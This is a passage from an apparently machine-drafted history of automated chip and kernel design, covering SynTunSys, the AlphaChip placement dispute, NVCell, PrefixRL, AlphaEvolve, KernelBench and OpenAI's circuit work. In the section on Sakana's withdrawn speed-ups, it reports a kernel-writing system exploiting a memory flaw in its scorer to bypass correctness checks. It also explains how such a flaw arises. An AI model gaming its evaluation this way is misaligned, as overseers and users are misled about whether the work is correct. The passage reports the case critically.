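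Several of the power factors also count the same saving, as voltage and pipelining did in the earlier estimates. Smaller gates and lower voltage both use up spare time, so time used for one is not available for the other. Low clock overhead, fast logic and good placement all create spare time, and each line of the table includes the power the designer could save by using it. Chinnery therefore calculated power with a model that adjusted pipelining, gate sizes and voltage together. In that model, pipelining overhead made a typical ASIC use 3.7 times as much energy per operation as a custom chip at a tight speed target. The figure was 2.0 for an excellent ASIC at its own tight target.

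### Why custom teams ran out of time

Achieving custom design's theoretical advantage also took more work than most teams could do. The ASIC flow was 16 times as productive as full custom design and about four times as productive as semi-custom design, in which engineers adapt library cells and place them by hand.

In an invented example, a project has 100 equal blocks and 160 engineer-months available. An automated block takes one month, a semi-custom block four, and a full custom block 16. Automating every block takes 100 months. The remaining 60 are enough to upgrade either four blocks to full custom, at 15 extra months each, or 20 blocks to semi-custom, at three extra months each. That leaves 80 to 96 blocks automated. If a late design change forces the team to redo two full custom blocks, the team needs another 32 months.

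The published designs fit this arithmetic. AMD synthesised its low-power Bobcat and Jaguar cores, with more than a million cells each, as single units apart from a few custom memories. IBM's 5.5 GHz mainframe processor still had custom datapaths, but fewer, and only where timing was critical. Chinnery wrote that by 2013 most custom projects automated the design of everything except memories and critical datapaths.

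Apple was an exception, using custom layout for its Swift core, which appeared in the iPhone 5 in 2012. Chinnery found that Swift traded speed against energy about as well as synthesised ARM cores did. The cores had different architectures, so the comparison does not show what hand layout contributed, but it does show that a company with ample resources could choose custom layout and still only match competitors' automated designs.

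### SynTunSys: automating the person who runs the tools

As tools took over layout, experts shifted to tuning the tools. IBM's synthesis flow had more than 1,000 settings for such things as how hard to work on timing and when to trade area for speed. Twenty on-off settings alone allow more than a million combinations, and one run could take hours or days. Designers chose settings by trial and error.

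IBM automated this trial and error with a program called SynTunSys. *Power reduction by aggressive synthesis design space exploration* (2013) describes a forerunner that IBM used to save power on its POWER7+ processor. *Scalable Auto-Tuning of Synthesis Parameters for Optimizing High-Performance Processors* (Ziegler, Liu and Carloni, 2016) describes the full system.

IBM's engineers first grouped the settings into about 300 "primitives", each with one purpose, such as restructuring the logic to save area. SynTunSys can only switch a primitive on or off, which makes the search much smaller but may miss some good combinations. The program scores each result by scaling its timing, power and wiring congestion to a common range and adding them with weights the designer chooses.

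A search starts with one run for each primitive alone. In one test SynTunSys had 49 primitives, which allow about 560 trillion combinations. The original version of the program kept the best six and tried every combination of those, which took another 57 runs. This works well if primitives that help individually also help when combined, but some conflict. For instance, restructuring logic for speed may work against aggressively saving area.

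A later version learned from such conflicts. It predicted the score of an untried combination by averaging the scores of its parts, then ran the combinations with the best predictions. When a pair did worse than predicted, the program lowered its estimate for every later combination that contained the pair. A full search needed no human attention and used 100 to 200 runs over three to five rounds. Because many runs were done in parallel, the search took a little over three to five times as long as a single run.

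On 12 test blocks, the original version of SynTunSys cut total negative slack (the sum of the amounts by which signals miss their deadlines) by 42 per cent, and the learning version cut it by 62 per cent. Both figures are relative to the tools' default settings, so they do not show how SynTunSys compares with experts.

*A Scalable Black-Box Optimization System for Auto-Tuning VLSI Synthesis Programs* (Ziegler, Liu and colleagues, 2016) compared SynTunSys with expert designers on about 200 blocks of the core of IBM's z13 mainframe processor. The baseline was the best result that each block's own designers had achieved, and in most cases they had already tuned the settings by hand. SynTunSys cut total negative slack by a further 36 per cent, power by 7 per cent, and the worst timing miss on paths inside the blocks by 60 per cent. These figures came from blocks with their wires already routed,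 so they are closer to the finished chip than the 12-block test was.

This was a crossover only in choosing settings, because the human experts were using the same synthesis software and were not drawing circuits. Ziegler and colleagues did not report how many runs the designers made, so part of the advantage may have come from trying far more combinations. On a later 14-nanometre server processor, SynTunSys cut total negative slack by more than 40 per cent and power by more than 10 per cent on average.

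Trying many runs can also produce good results by luck, because some design tools give different results from identical inputs. Ziegler, Reddy and Franch tested this on five blocks in *Design Flow Parameter Optimization with Multi-Phase Positive Nondeterministic Tuning*, running the default settings 150 times and giving SynTunSys a similar number of runs. The worst internal timing misses of the five blocks added up to 257 picoseconds with the default settings and 64 with SynTunSys, so most of the gain came from better settings. A new version used this variation between runs by running each promising combination three times, keeping the best result and starting a second search from it. Its best form reduced the total to 16 picoseconds, and the blocks used slightly less power.

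By then IBM had used SynTunSys on all its server processors for more than ten years. Designers still wrote the logic description and set the weights in the score. The program ranked the results, but the designer chose which ones to route, and sometimes preferred a lower-ranked one that solved a particular problem in a block.

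## Learned chip placement and cell layout, 2020 to 2026

SynTunSys chose settings for IBM's design tools but left the layout to those tools. From 2020, researchers at Google and Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train programs to make layout decisions directly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards.

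Google applied reinforcement learning to macro placement. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, explain why macro placement had been hard to automate. Software can spread small standard cells smoothly across a chip and then nudge them into rows with little harm. But nudging a large macro to remove an overlap can spoil much of the circuit around it, so designers usually adjusted large macros by hand.

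### One macro at a time

Google's method divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into a few hundred clusters. A neural network then places the macros one by one, each at the centre of a grid square. A mask rules out squares where the macro would overlap another, because without it the network took a very long time to learn to avoid overlaps. Once the macros are placed, a simple program positions the clusters by treating wires as springs that pull connected parts together.

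The software then scores the layout. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula, with weights that Google engineers recommended to them:

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength is the average half-perimeter estimate per connection, as a fraction of the chip's width plus height. Density is the average fullness of the most crowded tenth of the grid squares. Congestion is the estimated share of the wiring space that the layout would use in the most crowded places. The reward is the negative of a cost that combines these three measures, and the network receives it only after placing every macro. The cost is a proxy objective with no estimate of timing or power.

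The network can also be trained on other circuits first, which is called pre-training. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their Google colleagues published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They wrote that in under six hours it generated chip floorplans "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and area. The six hours did not include 48 hours of pre-training. Their main evidence came from five blocks of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. They also reported that the method beat simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placement program.

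### The dispute, 2022 to 2024

"Stronger Baselines", a draft by a second team at Google, argued that the *Nature* paper had compared its method with a poor version of annealing. According to Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the team gave annealing two more kinds of move, a better starting arrangement and the same computing resources as the learned method. They then tested both on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. Annealing typically scored better on the cost function in less time, and on the public circuits the learned method's layouts needed about 20 per cent more wire.

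Google declined to publish the draft in February 2022. A company committee judged its conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts that let the learned method beat the improved annealing. They point out that Markov co-wrote the draft without saying so in the later critique, and held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Most participants had a stake in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own method, and Kahng, who led the San Diego group that tested it next, had helped write RePlAce.

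Google released much of its code in January 2022, but supplied the cost calculation and the program that places the clusters only in compiled form. Cheng, Kahng and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reverse-engineered both and published their own versions. Their 2023 study used three open processor designs (Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool), each in 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre processes, for six cases. They sent every macro placement through the same commercial software for the remaining steps and measured the routed chip.

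Annealing scored better than Google's method on the placement objective in four of the six cases and used less wire in five, while Google's method had better total timing in four. Human experts did better than Google's method on the two larger designs. Cheng and colleagues also found that the released code took starting positions from commercial design software, a step the *Nature* paper did not mention. The finished Ariane layout needed 7 to 10 per cent less wire with those positions than when every component started at a single point.

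Markov combined the draft and the San Diego study in a critique first posted in 2023, with no new experiments. His strongest argument is that the better timing the *Nature* paper claimed on five blocks could be due to chance, because results varied so much between training runs. When the San Diego group trained the network repeatedly on one circuit, the standard deviation of the total timing miss (total negative slack) was more than half its average.

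*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by Goldie and colleagues, who said a *Nature* editor had told them that little needed correcting. For the addendum, they tested one TPU block without any starting positions, and the wirelength changed only slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* named the method AlphaChip and released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

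Critics wanted results on public circuits. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Patrick Madden, a computer scientist who has compared placement programs for more than 20 years. By his figures, averaged over 18 public circuits, Google's method needed 35 per cent more wire than RePlAce, and annealing needed 17 per cent more. Madden took the figures for Google's method from the San Diego group's runs.

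In November 2024 Goldie and colleagues replied to the 2023 study, with four main objections:

- The San Diego group had not pre-trained the network, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go.
- It had used 26 processes to generate trial placements where the *Nature* paper used 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) in place of 16.
- It had stopped training before the results levelled off.
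- It had tested 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre designs, whereas Google's blocks were at 7 nanometres or below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities.

The lack of pre-training was the most serious problem, because learning from earlier chips was supposed to be the method's main advantage over annealing. The San Diego group had followed Google's instructions, which described training from scratch as sufficient. Google also had not yet released a pre-trained network.

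### The updated assessment

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then repeated the work with these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, whose text dates from November 2025, used both Google's pre-trained network and training from scratch. It added an academic 7-nanometre process, bringing the total to nine cases, and Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane. The group raised the number of computing processes generating trial placements to 256 and trained for up to 400 iterations, instead of the 200 Google's instructions suggested. When a run on a large circuit failed to converge, they repeated it up to twice. Commercial software again completed every layout in the nine cases, and the group reported power, area and timing after routing. Google's public Ariane lacked the data needed for routing and timing, so for that design and its enlarged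 copies the group reported only the proxy cost and an estimate of wire length after the standard cells were placed.

They also strengthened the annealing baseline. Their program ran 80 annealing searches at once and paused nine times to copy the eight best arrangements to all 80. It lowered the proxy cost by up to 26 per cent compared with their 2023 version, using a quarter of the processor threads. With the stronger annealing, the finished 45-nanometre circuits used less wire and power in all three cases, but total timing improved in only one.

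The results for BlackParrot, a 220-macro design, in the 45-nanometre process show how far proxy cost and final timing can diverge. Computing effort is in processor-hours, counting one GPU as ten processors.

| Source of macro placement | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Total timing miss (ns) | Power (mW) | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 | 4,822 | 19,068 |
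| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 4,569 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 4,512 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 4,485 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 4,429 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | 4,470 | – |

Annealing had the best proxy cost and the worst timing, while the human expert had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. The formula explains part of this:

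annealing: 0.054 + 0.5 × 0.711 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.878

human expert: 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263

The wirelength terms are identical, so the expert's layout was penalized only for estimated crowding. The routing software still completed both layouts without breaking any design rules. The expert had accepted crowding that turned out to be harmless, and got much better timing.

Annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on proxy cost in six of the nine cases and on routed wire length in seven, but AlphaChip had better total timing in most cases. Annealing was therefore better at minimising Google's cost function, and used less compute, but its final chips were not better on every measure. Human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip more consistently. Their layouts had a smaller total timing miss in all nine cases, although AlphaChip used less wire on Ariane, the smallest design,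 in two of the three processes. Cadence's placer used the least wire of all in eight cases.

Pre-training helped, as Google had argued. On BlackParrot in the 7-nanometre process, it cut AlphaChip's routed wire from 11.4 to 8.9 metres, but the human expert's layout needed only 6.5 metres. On a quadrupled version of Google's Ariane, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed in three attempts, while the pre-trained network succeeded after 189 hours. Annealing took 10 hours, and its layout needed an estimated 12 per cent less wire. On the original Ariane, however, the pre-trained network learned no faster than the untrained one, unlike in Google's tests.

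The group checked its use of AlphaChip against a published Google result. On Google's Ariane, its pre-trained run reached a cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's repository. The group also in effect withdrew one earlier criticism, because starting positions from commercial software made little difference in the new tests.

Some of Google's objections still stand. The 7-nanometre process was an academic model, and the TPU blocks remain private. The group also used the old program to position clusters in its main tests, because it wanted to judge the 2021 method. Google now recommends a better program, DREAMPlace, which cut wirelength by about 2 per cent in tests by Jiang and colleagues on four private Google designs. That is much less than the gaps on BlackParrot.

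### AlphaChip in Google's own chips

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is its use in Google's own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the later Trillium. It also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip's layouts used less wire on average than those of the TPU design team, by a wider margin in each generation. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs.

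Google also ran a blind comparison in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled placements from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial programs, using only final quality figures. Seven other specialists then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best placement most often, followed by the human experts. It beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost to it on 4, and beat the other on 15 and lost to it on 1, with the rest tied. In some ways this was a better test than the San Diego one, because the judging was blind, the blocks were real products and the human experts worked on them professionally. But Google has not published the underlying figures, and licence terms prevent it from detailing the commercial programs' results.

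Markov suggested that Google might use inferior layouts on unimportant blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the method. Their answer is partly persuasive, since engineers would be unlikely to adopt more AlphaChip layouts in each generation if those layouts made the chips worse.

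Google's use of AlphaChip does not show how its layouts compare with engineers' layouts on average. Suppose a design team compares its own layout with AlphaChip's on every block and keeps the better one. AlphaChip's layouts would appear in the product even if they were better on only a third of the blocks, and each one used would be better than the team's. The method would then be useful to Google without being better than its engineers overall.

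Google's results and San Diego's may both be accurate. Google pre-trains the network on blocks from earlier TPU generations, and many blocks change only gradually from one generation to the next. According to Markov, a 2022 Google study found that pre-training on earlier versions of the same circuit improved layouts slightly, while pre-training on varied TPU blocks only saved time. The San Diego tests used circuits unfamiliar to the network, so they measured how well its training transferred to other companies' designs.

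### Learning a reward from expert layouts

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a Design Automation Conference (DAC) paper from Nanjing University and Huawei, attributes the gap between learned placers and human experts to the reward. Most later learned placers, such as MaskPlace, are rewarded for short wires after placing each macro. Experts also consider how data flows through the design, which blocks belong together, and whether the macros leave awkward notches and dead space between them. Experts find much of this knowledge hard to write as a formula.

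Chen and colleagues therefore derived the reward from finished layouts. They took 50 expert-assisted layouts of one design and broke each into steps, as if the expert had placed the macros one after another. Each step consisted of a partly filled chip, the next macro and the expert's position for it. One version, EIM-D, searches for a reward under which the expert's whole sequence of choices scores well. The other, EIM-P, compares each expert position with a random legal one and learns to score the expert's higher. The network then trains on the learned reward instead of wirelength.

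One test of a reward is how often it scores the expert's position for a macro above all of a set of random alternatives. On superblue1, a large contest design, the wirelength reward ranked the expert's position first 12 per cent of the time. The learned rewards EIM-D and EIM-P, both trained on that design, did so 78 per cent and 100 per cent of the time. On superblue18, which neither had seen, EIM-D fell to 38 per cent and EIM-P to 9 per cent, the same as random guessing, so EIM-P had in effect memorised superblue1.

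The finished layouts support the diagnosis. On Ariane, MaskPlace used less wire than the expert, but its total timing miss was about 36 per cent larger. EIM-D used more wire than either and had better timing than MaskPlace. On superblue1, EIM-D still did worse than the expert, with 12 per cent more wire and a total timing miss a third larger. EIM-P beat the expert there on the slowest path.

On seven contest designs not used to train the rewards, EIM-D used about 8 per cent less wire than the two wirelength-trained methods on average and had about a quarter fewer paths that missed their deadlines. Chen and colleagues did not compare these layouts with expert ones, so the results show that automation improved but not that it overtook experts. The method also needs expert layouts to learn from, and a reward that favours expert choices does little to make the network surpass the experts.

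### NVCell: laying out the cells themselves

Nvidia automated a smaller job, the layout of standard cells. A chip company needs a library of these cells for each new manufacturing process, and engineers have traditionally drawn the transistors and wires inside every cell by hand. In 2021 Haoxing Ren and Matthew Fojtik of Nvidia described NVCell, a program that produces these layouts. Search methods arrange the transistors and draw trial wiring. A network trained by reinforcement learning then adds small pieces of metal to fix violations of the factory's design rules, such as wires that end too close together.

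Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist and Chang's co-author on the 2000 proposal about critical wires, said in 2022 that NVCell completed 92 per cent of a cell library without errors and that 12 per cent of those cells were smaller than the human versions. NVCell therefore improved on about 11 per cent of the library, and people still had to draw the 8 per cent it did not complete. Ren and Fojtik had reported that over 90 per cent of the cells occupying a single row were equal to or smaller than the human ones, so most of the other completed cells probably matched the human versions in size.

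Nvidia reported in 2026 that its program lays out a cell library overnight on one GPU, with cells that match or beat human designs. The same job used to take about 80 person-months, or nearly 13,000 hours of skilled work at 160 hours a month. The figures are Nvidia's own, but the company has a strong reason to get them right because it repeats these cells millions of times on each chip. The comparison covers quality as well as effort, so it amounts to a crossover.

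### PrefixRL: searching for better adders

PrefixRL, which Rajarshi Roy, Jonathan Raiman and colleagues at Nvidia introduced in 2021, designs the logic of adders, not their layout. The slow part of adding two numbers is the carry, which may have to travel from the lowest digit to the highest. A designer can shorten the journey by working out, for each group of digits, two facts: whether the group produces a carry by itself (G), and whether it would pass on a carry that arrives from below (P). A small circuit joins a high group H to the low group L beside it:

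G = G(H) or (P(H) and G(L))

P = P(H) and P(L)

The designer can join groups in any order, as long as each join combines neighbouring groups. An 8-bit adder that joins one digit at a time needs 7 joins in 7 levels, because each join must wait for the one before it. A well-known tree arrangement needs 12 joins but only 3 levels. For 64 bits, the first method needs 63 joins in 63 levels, and the tree needs 192 joins in 6 levels. An enormous number of arrangements between these two trade size for speed.

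The numbers of joins and levels only approximate a circuit's area and delay. In a real circuit, a join that feeds many others needs larger gates or extra amplifying cells, so an arrangement with fewer joins can take up more area. PrefixRL's network starts from an ordinary adder and adds or removes one join at a time. After each change, a synthesis tool builds the circuit from standard cells and measures its area and delay. The reward is the improvement in a weighted mix of the two.

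Roy and colleagues reported 32-bit adders up to 16 per cent smaller, and 64-bit adders up to 30 per cent smaller, than earlier designs at the same speed. Nvidia later reported a 64-bit adder 25 per cent smaller than one from a leading commercial tool, at the same delay. Its Hopper GPU, announced in 2022, contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed this way. The search took about 32,000 GPU-hours for the 64-bit case, but Nvidia can reuse the result.

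PrefixRL improved on published textbook structures designed by experts and on existing software, but it was not compared with full custom designs. Its circuits use static standard cells, and a custom team could still build a faster adder with dynamic logic.

### Why cell layout crossed over and macro placement did not

The two Nvidia programs could measure what they were trying to improve. The width of a single-row cell determines its area, and a design-rule check gives a definite pass or fail. PrefixRL ran real synthesis after every change. Running a full design flow on every trial macro placement would be far too slow. In the version of AlphaChip that the San Diego group tested, each training iteration uses 256 trial placements, so 400 iterations need about 100,000. Chen and Han measured an average of 3.7 hours for a full flow on other circuits. At that rate, the trial placements would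 take 43 years of computing, or two months with 256 copies of the commercial software running in parallel.

Macro placement programs therefore train on a proxy, and a weak one. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip placements of Ariane with fairly low proxy cost and compared their ranking by cost with their ranking by final quality. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is +1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.40 for routed wire and 0.09 for total timing. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is

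(1 + correlation) / 2

The placement with the lower cost had better timing about 55 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a coin toss would predict. Goldie and colleagues reply that a weak correlation can still guide learning, and that the San Diego group's 2023 test left out the high-cost placements, where the cost function may separate good from bad more clearly. Both points are reasonable, but a program that competes with experts has to tell good placements from very good ones.

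The problems also differ in size. A cell holds at most a few dozen transistors, and a library contains thousands of similar cells, so a program can train on many similar problems. A large block has hundreds of macros and perhaps millions of standard cells, and every block is different. NVCell also replaced slow manual work, whereas AlphaChip had to compete with placement software developed over decades, some of which finishes in minutes.

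Nvidia already had a human-drawn version of each cell, made for the same process and under the same rules, so the baseline was clear. For macro placement, by contrast, outside researchers cannot run the rival programs on Google's blocks, and Google has not published final figures for its own method on the San Diego circuits.

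## Language models write kernels and circuits, 2023 to 2026

AlphaChip and NVCell each make one kind of layout decision. Language models, which learn from large collections of text how to continue a document, can write whole programs. They can also write circuit designs, because engineers describe circuits in text. This made it possible to automate two jobs that earlier tools had mostly left to experts: reorganising a kernel's data and calculations, and deciding how a circuit divides its work between clock cycles.

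In 2023, researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering designed a chip called QTcore-C1 in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 and fabricated it. Later systems replaced most of that conversation with automatic tests.

### Propose, test, score, repeat

Most of these systems run the same loop. A model receives a working program and a request for a faster one, and writes several candidates. The system runs each candidate on sample inputs and discards any that give wrong answers. It scores the rest with a timer, or with a synthesis tool for circuits. The best candidates go into the next request, often with their scores, and the model writes variations on them.

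Unlike ATLAS, a language model can write a version that nobody listed in advance. That version may be subtly wrong, so the loop depends heavily on the test that checks each version.

Suppose a kernel adds up a list eight numbers at a time. A list of 1,027 numbers has three left over, and the kernel needs a few extra instructions to add them. A candidate without those instructions is slightly faster and gives the right total whenever the length is a multiple of eight. If every test list has 1,024 numbers, the loop will select the broken version.

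### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, a forerunner, used reinforcement learning rather than a language model. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it treats writing assembly code as a game. Each move adds one instruction to a program, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it is.

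They chose routines that sort three, four or five numbers, which general sorting programs call repeatedly on small pieces of a long list. Such short routines are easy to check. Three numbers, for example, have only 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so a test can cover them all.

AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, while the best human version took 18. The human version first ordered B and C so that B was no larger than C, and later computed the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's version computed the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer because C cannot be smaller than B. AlphaDev saved four of 46 instructions for five numbers and none for four numbers.

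This baseline was strong because experts had refined these short sequences for decades. LLVM's C++ library adopted the new routines, its first change to that code in more than ten years. Sorting became up to 70 per cent faster for lists of five numbers but only about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000, where other work takes most of the time. People were also still finding new routines, and in July 2023 the programmer Cassio Neri published one for three numbers under the title *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

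### AlphaEvolve on code that experts had already tuned

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which runs the full loop with Google's Gemini language models, in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reported results on several parts of Google's infrastructure.

| Target | Baseline | Had experts tuned it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | Google's rule for cutting matrices into blocks | Yes | 23% faster |
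| FlashAttention, a kernel for running language models on GPUs | The compiler's output | Experts designed the method, and a compiler chose the instructions | 32% faster |
| Steps before and after FlashAttention | The compiler's output | Mostly the compiler | 15% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Google's Verilog code | Yes | Removed unneeded bits |

The matrix kernel is the best evidence of a crossover, because Google spends heavily on training its models and so had a strong reason to tune that code well. Blocking is also the change that compilers had failed to make on their own. The work took days of automated experiments, whereas engineers would have needed months.

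The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by about 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time, so it must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training run:

0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.05

AlphaEvolve's simplification of a TPU circuit probably did not make the finished circuit smaller, because the synthesis software found the same simplification independently. Google's designers confirmed that the change was correct.

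### KernelBench and its baseline

Outside researchers could not repeat Google's tests on private code. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a public alternative, *KernelBench*, from 250 tasks written in PyTorch, the most widely used software for machine learning. The model must write a GPU kernel that gives the same output as the PyTorch version. The score counts only kernels that are both correct and fast enough:

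fast(p) = share of tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the baseline

Fast(1) is the percentage of a model's kernels that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. If a model writes ten kernels, and eight are correct but only three of those beat PyTorch, its fast(1) is 30 per cent. In the first tests, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of tasks when working without feedback. They did better when they could see error messages and timings and try again.

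PyTorch is a stronger baseline for some tasks than for others. For a single common operation such as matrix multiplication, it calls library code that Nvidia's specialists have tuned for years. For a chain of operations, it normally finishes each one before starting the next. If the task is to double a million numbers and then add one to each, PyTorch writes the doubled numbers to memory and reads them back before adding, for a total of four million transfers. A kernel that does both steps at once needs only two million. An expert would make the same change, so a kernel that is faster than PyTorch here is not necessarily faster than one an expert would write.

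In a later experiment by Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), a language model search produced a matrix multiplication kernel only about 1 per cent faster than PyTorch's. For layer normalisation, a simpler operation that rescales numbers inside a neural network, it produced one almost five times as fast. The second gain was probably larger because PyTorch's layer normalisation kernel had received less attention, not because the model was better at that task.

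The tests also had weaknesses. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, removed dozens of tasks before running its own study, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). Some had nearly constant correct outputs, so a kernel could pass while ignoring its input. On the remaining tasks, the best kernels from several models ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch on average.

### Sakana's withdrawn speed-ups

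In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system named after Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. The company said the system wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Gains of that size should have looked suspicious, because PyTorch already used Nvidia's tuned code for many of these operations.

Outsiders tried the kernels within days, and one reported that a kernel was about three times slower than ordinary code. Sakana then withdrew its claims and explained that its system had found a flaw in how the scoring program handled memory, which in some cases let a kernel bypass the correctness check.

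Such a flaw can arise without anyone intending it. If the scoring program runs the PyTorch version first, frees the memory that held the answer, and then gives the same memory to the new kernel for its output, a kernel that does nothing will appear to return the right answer almost instantly. A search that keeps the fastest candidate will tend to keep this one as soon as the model happens to write it.

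Later that year, the Sakana researchers published a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They found that existing benchmarks had loopholes and tested kernels under too few conditions. On the new benchmark, their system still beat PyTorch on some practical tasks, but by much smaller margins than before.

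### Kernels for a chip with no established library

By 2026 OpenAI was using its models to program Jalapeño, a chip it designed for inference, which means running trained language models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by the company's human experts. The comparison covers only selected parts of one language model.

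The baseline here is expert code, unlike much of KernelBench, but the code is new. Jalapeño had not yet entered service, and OpenAI did not say how long its experts had spent on the code. Goto and his successors had years to improve their kernels for each family of processors. A better comparison at equal effort is how quickly OpenAI's team adapted the software to new work. With help from OpenAI's models, the team brought three language models that were not in the original plan to high performance on the chip within two months.

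The chip's designers also made the job easier. They gave Jalapeño predictable timing and let programs specify where data sits and when it moves, so that both people and models could program it. Backus's team had restricted Fortran's loops for a similar reason.

### OpenAI's work on circuits

OpenAI described its circuit work in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on 18 November 2026. Its models wrote or edited register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies the values a circuit's registers hold at each clock tick and the logic between them. The table draws on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026).

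| Work | Measure | Baseline | People's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in Jalapeño | Area of standard cells | The chip team's own version | Designed the chip, estimated the savings, tested the silicon | About 13% less in the vector unit, 10% less in the matrix unit |
| Blocks in AMD's flagship GPU | PPA | AMD's heavily tuned design | AMD chose which changes to adopt | Up to 14% better |
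| Two existing RISC-V cores | Estimated instructions per second | The best run, set to 1.0 | Supplied the cores, tests and limits | GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both |
| The same cores from a written specification | Estimated instructions per second | The best run, set to 1.0 | Wrote the requirements and a template for the connections | GPT-6.2 Astra scored above 0.7 and about 0.75 |

Synthesis software simplifies the logic between registers but has little freedom to move the registers themselves. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* (郑, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the work, illustrates why this matters with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. A chain of adders does the 15 additions one after another, while a tree does them in four levels.

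The designer must also decide which intermediate results to store between clock cycles. Storing the 16 products takes 16 × 16 = 256 bits. The first level of additions reduces them to eight sums of 17 bits, or 136 bits, and the second to four sums of 18 bits, or 72 bits. Storing later results takes fewer registers but puts more work in the first clock cycle. A model that rewrites the RTL can try each option.

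#### Jalapeño

OpenAI's engineers began using language models on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. The models changed how the chip's arithmetic circuits shared hardware and how they split calculations between clock cycles. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 per cent less area after synthesis and delivered its result in one cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by about as much and was no slower. Tests on manufactured chips confirmed that the changes worked, but the area savings for whole units are the design team's estimates.

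The accounts differ on which model did the early work. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026) names GPT-4o, while 郑 names o3-mini. Both are much weaker than the models of late 2026. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the models improved components that people had already optimised.

The people who designed the baseline had worked quickly, however. OpenAI put the time from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, at nine months. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counted about 16 months from the first hiring. Either is very short for a new chip, and a hurried team leaves more improvements for a search to find. A saving of 10 or 13 per cent against their design is useful, but it does not show that automation has overtaken the best custom arithmetic.

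#### What AMD's 14 per cent measures

AMD's baseline was harder to beat because its engineers had improved the design over several years. Zheng noted that at this stage, even a 1 or 2 per cent improvement can take a lot of engineering.

The 14 per cent is the largest improvement in PPA on parts of AMD's flagship GPU. 凤凰网 identifies these parts as key "IP modules", which are reusable blocks of a chip's design. The figure is not an average over all the blocks or a gain for the whole GPU. If a block took up 5 per cent of a chip and became 14 per cent smaller, the chip would shrink by only 0.7 per cent.

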